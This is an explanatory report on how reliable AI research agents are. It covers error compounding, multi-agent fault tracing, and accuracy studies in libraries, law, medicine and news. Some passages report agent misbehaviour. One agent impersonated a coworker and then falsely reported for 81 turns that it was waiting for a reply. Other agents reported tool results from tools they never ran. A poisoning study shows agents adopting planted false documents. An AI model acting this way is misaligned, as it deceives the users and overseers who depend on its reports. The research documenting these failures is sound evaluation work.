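An early mistake reaches the final answer when later steps treat it as correct. An agent that has saved an unsuitable source can quote it accurately, cite it correctly and still mislead the reader. Agents sometimes recover, but in studies of failed runs they usually ignored evidence they could have used to correct themselves. Checks along the way help, but checking every step takes a lot of extra work, and no study described here has shown that the benefit justifies it.

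### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

Now suppose a check catches 80% of errors and the agent corrects every one it catches. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% a step, and the chance of completing a 50-step run without errors rises to about 90% (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905).

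Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Steps that succeed | Chance that 50 steps all succeed | Steps before success becomes a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.8% | 90% | 346 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

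A rise from 99% to 99.8% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks five times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that the risk of error never changes, that one error does not make another more likely, and that any error ruins the task. Real tasks differ on all three points. A search agent that tries a useless synonym loses a few seconds, while one that drops a date limit may spoil everything that follows.

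### Why steps are not independent

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

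The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but their size did not help when the history contained errors. The models may have been copying those errors, just as the trading agents that inherited drift seemed to copy another agent's record.

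Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. This works well for a sum, but a research agent may not gain as much because it has to build on its earlier notes. Asking the other models to verify their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

It is harder to say whether the risk of failure rises or falls over a realistic task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord has since concluded that it falls as the task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curves behind this conclusion cannot establish it, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones.

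Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the 10% tasks have failed and the average risk among the rest is about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. Running the same task several times gives better evidence of how risk changes during a task. For five leading models, Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests that the risk rises, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

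### From a lost limit to a confident summary

The agent in the reading-list example went wrong when it dropped the lecturer's requirement to use only licensed databases. Suppose the lecturer had also asked for a short summary of the trials for students. The table shows how the mistake would reach that summary.

| Stage | What the agent does | Does it follow from the stage before? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost limit | Sets out to find as many relevant trials as possible | No, this is the mistake |
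| Poor search | Searches the open web | Yes, the web has more trials |
| Poor source | Saves a preprint that reports 45% less knee pain | Yes, it is recent and on the subject |
| Confident summary | Writes, "Peer-reviewed trials show that exercise can cut knee pain by 45%" | Yes, if everything on the list is peer-reviewed |

The agent makes one mistake and then three reasonable decisions. A reviewer who compared the summary with the saved sources would find the 45% figure where the agent said it was. The reviewer would have to go back to the lecturer's request to find the mistake.

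The agent also had a chance to correct its mistake. Preprint servers usually label their papers as not yet peer-reviewed, so the page where the agent found the figure probably included that warning.

Failed runs often include missed chances to correct the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required research. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible after another two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

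Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. The researchers studied only failed runs, so these figures cannot show how often agents recover. They used Claude to annotate the runs. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and in 37 of those Claude placed the origin of the fault earlier than that mistake. The origin and the decisive mistake can differ because a fault can enter some time before the last good chance to prevent the failure.

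Some failures came from the software around the agents rather than from an agent's judgement. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, with no sign to the reader that this had happened.

### One wrong value in a tool call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested the effect of an early mistake by deliberately introducing one. Agents carried out tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In half of the runs, the test harness changed one value in the agent's first tool call to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days away. The agent then received the wrong result and continued the task.

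A program compared each run with the correct tool calls and results. Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the single change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and the tools rejected none of its calls, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

Agents had solved 277 of those 376 tasks without the change, but they failed 186 of the 277 with it. They still solved the other 91, about a third. The program checks the values that the tool received, so in most of these 91 tasks the agent presumably repeated the call with the right value. The paper nevertheless describes such recovery as rare.

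A common way of grading agents would have missed most of the damage. Three AI judges that compared the answers with reference texts found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The reference texts described the tasks but did not contain the correct answers, so a fluent report on the wrong city could pass.

The study also counted how often agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge identified. Much of this false reporting came from the harness described earlier, which accepted an answer before the tool had started.

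An agent that invents results can look robust. The altered value raised Gemini's error rate by only 0.6 points, because Gemini ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and was nearly always wrong anyway.

These models are all old, and the harness did not specify which fields each tool required. Adding this information raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy in unaltered runs from 28.2% to 54.5%, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current product.

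### Which component introduced the fault?

Many deep research products divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises pages, a researcher combines the summaries into notes, and a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, assembles the final report. Each agent can distort what it receives, and the agents after it then work from the distorted version.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) traced citation faults through three open-source systems. The researchers compared each sentence with the material that the agent writing it had received, instead of with the original web pages. This separates an agent's own faults from those it inherited. They sorted the faults into four types:

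- The agent invented something that its material did not support.
- It relied on material that had no citation.
- It left out the citation altogether.
- It gave some of the necessary citations but not all.

They then traced each unsupported sentence in the final report back to an agent that had introduced a fault. An AI judge made the decisions and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

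| System and agent | Sentences with a fault | Share of those faults that were inventions | Share of final-report faults traced to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q researcher | 71% | 79% | 15% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | 31% | 31% | 85% |
| MS-Agent researcher | 47% | 92% | 0% |
| MS-Agent chapter writer | 62% | 78% | 47% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 17% | 0% | 53% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50% | Most | 0% |
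| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 93% | Most | 100% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the lower-level agents mostly invented content, while the orchestrator mostly mishandled citations. For example, MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the chapter writer's internal notes, which readers could not open. TrajectoryKit's agents invented content at every level, and its orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

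The likely reason is model strength. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the agents below it, whereas TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout. The researchers did not test this by swapping the models, so the explanation is an inference.

The last column probably overstates the orchestrators' share of the faults. The tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then lost the claim's citation, the fault is assigned to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher had faults in 71% of its sentences and may have caused more than 15% of the problems.

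Agents that handled one document at a time were far more reliable. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 4% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised several pages together. One fix therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes. A separate fix added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

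On 50 questions, each fix raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%, without lowering the reports' overall quality. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the added sentence. The standard errors on the share of supported claims were 3 to 4 points, so chance may account for part of that gain. But adding the sentence takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even if the true benefit is small.

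### A false source among good ones

The mistake can also begin in a source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a search returns a credible-looking document that supports a false conclusion. The documents contained false content but no hidden instructions to the agent. The researchers added them to private search results for 100 research tasks and kept them off the public web.

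They tested Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different models. They measured the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion. A report that only mentioned or rejected it did not count.

An average of 54.7% of the reports from the open-source systems reached the false conclusion with one false document, compared with none without it. Adding more false documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61% with three. Gemini's rate was lower with one false document, at 27%, but rose to 54% with three.

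The agents' models could recognise the documents as false. The researchers kept only documents that five models, including the three used in the open-source systems, had all judged misleading when asked to verify them. An agent in the middle of a research task seems not to check whether a document is misleading.

Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting the research, 44.2% when they saw them during the research, and 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. An early mistake has more time to spread, but the agent also has more chance to find better evidence and discard the false claim.

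The researchers tried two checks on DeerFlow. In one, they instructed it before the research to treat retrieved claims as unverified until other reliable sources confirmed them. In the other, a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Check | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
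| Second agent after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both checks helped, but combining them was not always better. With the weakest model, 62% of reports were wrong when both checks were used, more than with either check alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. A library that uses a second agent as a check should have it search different sources.

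Every task had a false document written for it, unlike most real questions, so these rates do not estimate how often research agents mislead people in ordinary use.

### Right once or right every time

To apply the arithmetic, an operator needs to know how reliable each step is, and ordinary test scores can mislead. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could test whether a model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and small changes to the question.

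The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the measure required consistent success. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the difference between getting a group right at least once and getting it right consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. A supplier that uses a cheap, fast model for the lower-level steps of a research agent may therefore lose more reliability than is visible in a demonstration.

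The exam does not measure agents, because each question takes a single turn and involves no tools. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned images, so a text-only catalogue search could be considerably more reliable. A library can still use the same method by running each trial question several times, with small changes in wording, and counting the questions for which every run is right.

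### Is it worth checking every step?

Sinha and colleagues at Google, whose position paper described the fluency trap, propose a "verification gate" at every step. One gate would check whether the available tools and budget allow the plan, another would check whether each piece of reasoning makes progress, and a third would simulate an action before the agent carries it out. An agent that failed a gate would try again or abstain. They do not test this design in the paper.

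It also proposes measures such as where the first error occurs and how often a gate leads to a successful recovery, which would be more informative than a final score. Another proposed measure, the lowest confidence at any step, could be badly misleading on a long task. If each of 50 independent steps has a 99% chance of success, the lowest value is 99%, but the whole run succeeds only about 60% of the time.

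Using a model to check all 50 steps takes at least 50 more model calls, plus time spent on false alarms. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct steps. An average run contains half an error, so the check catches 0.4 errors and raises about 2.5 false alarms per run, roughly six for every error it catches. A false alarm might also lead the agent to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

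Checks that run quickly are not necessarily useful either. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* tested a simple program that stopped an agent after repeated tool errors or when its answer contained a number absent from the tool results. The program took about seven millionths of a second per run. With GPT-4o mini, it appeared to cut wrong answers from 55.8% of tasks to 32.8%, but it did so by withholding a third of all answers. Withholding the same number at random would have cut them to 37.1%. When the researcher graded the runs more strictly, the program did worse than random withholding. It also failed to detect tool calls with altered values, because those calls ran normally.

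The 90% success rate in the opening calculation depends on a check that catches 80% of each kind of error. A check that never receives the lecturer's limits will catch none of the errors that break them. Wang and colleagues judged that the most useful controls would be a fixed record of the task's requirements, an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored, and fresh checks of the agent's beliefs against the outside world. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In the others, the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan again. These are judgements about past runs, and nobody installed the controls to test them.

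For the reading list, a few checks would cover the main risks at much lower cost. Ordinary software could check each search and saved item against the lecturer's dates and permitted databases without extra model calls. A second model could read each source as the agent adds it to the notes and look for anything that rules it out, such as a preprint label. A final check could compare the summary with both the notes and the original request. Simulating an action first would be worth the expense for steps that are hard to undo, such as ordering an article, but not for another search of the catalogue.

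## How accurate are AI research tools in libraries, law and medicine?

AI research tools often give answers that are mostly right but omit something essential or cite a source that doesn't support them. The strongest evidence comes from law, where the best agents gave fully correct answers to about 56% of difficult US legal questions in November 2026. Library studies have mostly tested chatbots, and the main medical tests of agents used products from 2025. Few of these studies examined how an agent reached its answer, so they provide little evidence about objective drift or tool misuse.

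### Libraries

In *Our place in the agentic AI loop*, Cox (2025) tried two deep research agents, one in the free version of ChatGPT and one in the University of Sheffield's version of Gemini. Cox mainly asked them which theories describe how academic research affects the real world. ChatGPT prompted Cox for clarification, then produced five pages based on 15 sources. Gemini provided an editable research plan, then produced 27 pages based on 33 references. Cox found both reports impressive and saw no invented citations.

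The main weakness was the choice of sources. Neither agent could use the library's licensed collections, so both drew largely on open websites, most of them American and all in English. Cox would be troubled if students or researchers relied on such reports. The trial was informal, and Cox says it was not an objective evaluation. Newer connectors to licensed content should ease the access problem.

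Cox's questions for suppliers will probably stay useful for longer. Cox wrote them in response to eight promises in an advert for agents by ServiceNow, a business software company.

| Promise | What an information professional would ask |
|---|---|
| Staff are free for more important work | How do managers keep control once they lose touch with the detail? |
| A human stays in the loop | Who is that person, and what control and skills do they have? |
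| People get the information they need | How accurate is it, and what happens when sources conflict? |
| The agent connects every part of the organisation | Can the data really be combined, and who may see it? |
| Productivity rises | Will staff have to work harder or lose their jobs? |
| Customers get better service | When, and on what terms, do people want to deal with AI? |
| The technology suits a diverse workforce | Do all groups use it and benefit equally? |
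| There is no social or environmental harm | What are the wider costs? |

Cox also asks whether a deep research agent would produce the same report twice and whether it tends to agree with the user.

Most other library studies tested chatbots. Shen's *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* reviews a 2025 study that gave four chatbots 28 real questions from Rider University's library chat. Gemini earned 53% of the available points, ChatGPT 4.0 48%, ChatGPT 3.5 45% and Copilot 39%. Answers also earned points for relevance, friendliness and how well they taught the reader, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. The chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy. All of these versions are now old.

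*Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) checked 400 references from the free versions of eight chatbots. It found that 26.5% had the right author, year, title, source and location, and nearly 40% were flawed or fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek invented no references. Copilot, Perplexity and Claude had the highest failure rates.

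The paper describes these chatbots as "autonomous agents", but it tested how well they produced references from a standard prompt, so its results are weak evidence about agents that search a catalogue and copy the details from a record. The audit also checked whether each reference was accurate but did not check whether the source supported a claim.

Chatbots that libraries run themselves can make similar mistakes. In *Challenges*, a lesson for library workers, Carson and Parrott cite Aisha, a library chatbot built on ChatGPT that promoted links and library services that did not exist. They don't report how often this happened.

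The University of South Florida tested its chatbot, LINK, in phases with library staff, faculty and students, and refined it between phases. LINK runs on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and draws on documents that the library prepared. In *User Perspectives on LINK* (Fruehauf, Schmidt and Boczar, 2026), users said they valued being able to ask questions at any hour, but noted that LINK could not search licensed databases. The survey recorded how accurate users thought LINK was. Users who don't notice a wrong answer could still rate it as accurate, so the library would also need to check a sample of answers.

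### From legal search tools to legal agents

Stanford researchers set the historical baseline for legal tools by testing three search-based assistants sold to lawyers. The assistants hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that an earlier Stanford study found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose chatbots. Because the two studies were separate, search may not explain the whole difference.

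Some wrong answers cited real cases. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's assistant 42%, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A tool that often gives incomplete answers can have a low hallucination rate without being very useful.

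The paper was last updated in May 2024, before the release of Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer search-based assistants. In July 2025, it collected answers to 200 US legal questions from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

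The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered, the same as ChatGPT. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers, on a measure that also rewarded good sources and clear presentation. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out details. They still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that required judgement or context.

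The suppliers had to agree to be tested and could withdraw before publication, which may have made the field look better than it is. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier took part but kept its results private. None of the market leaders appeared in the published results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

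*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Vals AI, has since tested 13 models as agents with a much stricter scoring rule. The models, released between February and June 2026, could search the web and US case law, open pages and retrieve saved passages. Practising attorneys wrote the 413 questions and listed the points a correct answer to each had to contain, about nine on average. An answer passed only if it included every point and all its citations were valid.

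| Model | Share of points earned with tools | Fully correct with tools | Fully correct without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 40.0% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 38.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83% | 30.8% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% | 12.6% | 2.2% |

The weakest model with tools beat the best model without them, so a chatbot's score is a poor substitute for a test of an agent built on the same model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching repeatedly, because the models without tools could not search at all.

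These scores look much worse than the 80% in the 2025 test because of the strict rule. If an agent had an independent 85% chance of including each of nine points, it would include all nine only 23% of the time (0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23). Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, which suggests its omissions were concentrated in certain questions.

Agents omitted at least one of the most important points in 29.5% of their answers. They did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities or compare jurisdictions, passing 20% of these and 30% of the others. Making more tool calls didn't reliably improve results. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 per question and Claude Opus 4.8 about 29.

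GPT-5.4 graded all the answers. In a trial on 45 answers, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87% of the time on whether an answer was fully correct, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. Drozdov and colleagues report no score for lawyers answering the same questions, so their results can't show whether agents do better or worse than lawyers by this standard.

Newer models have improved on these scores. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 55.77%, and three other models tied for second with 55.29%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 116 of the 208 test questions correctly, one more than each of the models in second place. Among those three, Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06.

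A newer model isn't always better at legal research. GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, slightly below the older GPT-5.5. Results also vary widely by area of law. The best models got 80% of health law questions fully right, but no model got more than 45.5% of family law questions right. A legal advice service that handles mainly family law should not rely on a model's overall score.

Some suppliers publish their own tests, which are harder to use. Harvey, a legal AI company, built its research benchmark from problems that leading models could not solve even with web search (Toulme, 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). A low score on it therefore does not show how often a tool makes mistakes in ordinary use. Thomson Reuters had attorneys review its CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks from the company's own benchmark, according to Alexander (2026) in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*.

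### Right answers with faulty research

An agent can reach the right legal answer despite making mistakes along the way. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined all the steps that 18 combinations of models and agent software took when answering questions about Chinese law. An AI judge looked for 27 kinds of error, including invented statutes, wrong deadlines, faulty tool calls and misread results.

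On objective questions, an average of 68% of the runs that reached a correct answer contained at least one legal error. An average of 37% contained an error in the agent's process, such as misreading a tool's output or contradicting itself. The rate of process errors ranged from 7% to 85%, depending on the model and the software around it, while the rate of legal errors ranged only from 61% to 78%.

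These percentages don't describe everyday legal work. For the questions with fixed answers, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on every attempt. Checking for so many kinds of error also makes the result sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged each of the 19 legal error types 2% of the time, independently, it would report at least one error in 32% of error-free runs (1 − 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.32).

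The result still matters to a lawyer who reuses an agent's reasoning as well as its conclusion. If a memo reaches the right answer but gives a wrong deadline in its analysis, the lawyer could repeat the error in a later case.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court decisions provide the most visible evidence of errors in real use. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

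The number has risen quickly. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

This does not mean that AI tools have become less accurate. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled and the share containing an invented case halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. It also leaves out invented cases that nobody caught or that a court didn't mention.

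Counts differ between databases, even for the same country and week. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Counts also depend on the unit. Law360 Canada (2026) describes a search that found 211 non-existent cases cited across 111 Canadian decisions. In 82 of those decisions, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible. A headline about this set of decisions could use any of the three numbers.

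The database also cannot show which kind of tool is safest. According to Vaquill AI's count, 587 US entries involve lawyers, and 466 of these list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. That conclusion requires knowing how often lawyers use each tool and which tool caused each error. The database has no field for whether the tool was a chatbot, a search-based assistant or an agent, so its total provides little evidence about agents.

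The database shows that invented authorities are still reaching courts years after the first well-known case, in 2023. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, but lawyers have submitted invented authorities too, and about 30 to 40 of the lawyers' entries name a product sold to lawyers. In one 2026 case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel.

Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge whose temporary order cited a non-existent decision and included invented legislative text. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool.

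### Medicine

Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research Agents*, a viewpoint article in a medical journal, bring together early tests of deep research agents. One of these, by Keplinger and colleagues in 2025, asked five agents to write a dermatology literature review. OpenAI's Deep Research had the most accurate references, but its results depended heavily on what the researchers checked:

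- About 95% of its references could be identified.
- About 70% were correct in every detail.
- More than half of the statements with a citation contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresented the source.

The deep research modes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity did much worse in the dermatology test, with fake authors or titles in roughly 47% to 50% of their references. In the general citation test by Rao and colleagues, the same Gemini mode appeared to invent only about 13% of its links. Both results can be right, because a working link can still be listed with the wrong author or title. The dermatology test also covered only one topic.

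Wong and colleagues conclude that blatantly invented references are largely a solved problem in the latest models. This may be true of newer products, but the Gemini and Perplexity results they cite are weak evidence for it. They also tested OpenAI's agent by asking it for recent biological markers that predict how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy. It produced a referenced table in under eight minutes. They found no errors when they checked the table against the original papers, but one trial is too few to show how often the agent succeeds.

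Systematic reviews are a harder test because they aim to find every relevant study and combine the results. Loke and colleagues compared OpenAI, Perplexity, Gemini and the general agent Manus with a published review of risk factors for short-sightedness. OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents could identify suitable studies and extract descriptive information fairly accurately. None of the tools could carry out a genuine meta-analysis, which pools the studies' results statistically. The tools' summary tables also often omitted or invented information.

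In a radiology study, most of the literature that deep research agents found was relevant (high precision), but they missed a good deal of the relevant literature (moderate recall). For example, if 100 relevant trials exist and an agent finds 60 studies, 57 of them relevant, its precision is 95% but it has missed 43 trials. A doctor who opened every link would be reassured by the results and would not see that trials were missing.

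On MedBrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of more than 1,000 questions that require evidence from several medical sources, leading agents answered only about a quarter correctly. MedResearcher-R1, a specialised medical agent, reached 27.5%, and OpenAI's agent reached 25.5%. The questions cover only cancer and blood disorders, and software graded the answers. These scores are too old to describe current agents, and researchers have since introduced others, such as *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The clinical test in *Verifiable by Construction* is newer, but it measured quoting rather than searching.

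Accurate answers can also be too difficult for patients to understand. OpenAI's Deep Research answered questions about knee ligament surgery more completely than DeepSeek R1, scoring 4.0 against 3.2, but its answers required a university reading level, while DeepSeek's suited readers aged about 14.

### Why accuracy means different things in each field

An invented library reference usually wastes some of a reader's time. In law, a person who files one may be fined, and a client may lose an argument that had merit. According to Vaquill AI, the median sum recorded in the US lawyer entries in Charlotin's database is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204. A medical error could injure a patient, but Wong and colleagues found little evidence from real clinical use, so nobody can say how often an agent's research has led to such an error. Medicine has no equivalent of Charlotin's database, so the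 lack of recorded cases doesn't show that agents are safe to use there.

Errors are easier to catch in law partly because an opponent has a reason to look for them. A librarian can confirm in seconds that a book exists, but rarely has time to check whether a reader's whole list is complete. Medical claims take the most expertise to check. A clinician has to find the cited trial, which may be behind a paywall, and then judge whether it was sound and whether it applies to the patient.

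Better source collections reduce some errors. The legal products in the 2025 Vals test scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality, though not on accuracy. Medicine has good databases, but Wong and colleagues note that deep research agents can't directly retrieve paywalled articles, and the studies they can reach vary in quality. Library agents had the same access problem in Cox's test.

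Even a carefully maintained collection can pick up false material. In 2023 a New York judge attached an AI-invented case to a ruling that penalised the lawyers who had cited it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the fake case's text and added links to its citations. Both databases replaced the text with an image within days. An agent that searched either one before the correction could have found the invented case in a trusted source.

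### Which failures could these tests detect?

None of these studies measured objective drift. Chatbots that answer once have no long task in which to drift. The legal agents did have long tasks, and some of their questions required an answer as of a particular date. If an agent relied on a later ruling, Drozdov and colleagues' grader could mark the answer wrong, but the answer alone would not show whether the agent stopped applying the date limit partway through or never applied it.

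Zhou and colleagues measured tool misuse directly, because their judge could read the tool calls and results. Drozdov and colleagues scored only final answers, but they also traced the agents' steps on one sample question about leased lorry trailers. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and included every required point, but cited no authority. The main results count both as failures, without distinguishing an agent that didn't search case law from one that didn't cite what it had found.

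The medical tests have the same limitation. When an agent's report includes an invented trial, you can't tell from the report whether the search failed, the agent misread a real paper, or it never searched.

Overconfidence is easier to see in a final answer, since presenting an invented case as real implies more certainty than the agent should have. But these studies did not compare stated confidence with accuracy, so they don't measure how well calibrated the tools are. The strict legal scoring also gives an agent no credit for admitting that it couldn't confirm a point, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. The 2025 Vals test sometimes gave partial credit when a product explained why it could not answer. A law firm running its own trial could also count separately the wrong answers that came with a warning.

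## How accurate are AI answers about news and public services?

AI assistants get many simple questions about news and public services right, but they often give outdated details, leave out conditions that matter, or cite sources that don't support the answer. In four sets of tests on US elections, the overall share of answers with wrong or outdated facts ranged from zero to nearly 36%, partly because the testers asked different questions. More answers fell short when testers also counted missing information, bias or poor sources. Nearly all the evidence comes from assistants that search and answer once. It is relevant to overconfidence and sourcing in agents, but provides little information about objective drift.

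### News answers judged by journalists

The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audience members and ranged from "Is Türkiye in the EU?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

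The broadcasters also asked their own local questions, which brought the total above 3,000 answers. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and accuracy problems 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
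| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably, as the other three assistants averaged about 34%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also tended to write phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link, or with a link to a different outlet. The test may have encouraged this, because every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

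Many factual errors came from outdated information. In May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A newsroom that tests an assistant on settled facts will therefore overestimate its accuracy on developing news.

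Quotations are a particular risk for journalists. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with the quote. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave quotes from the union and the city council that the evaluators could not find anywhere. It also reworded a real quote from the union's leader, so a reporter who copied it would have misquoted her.

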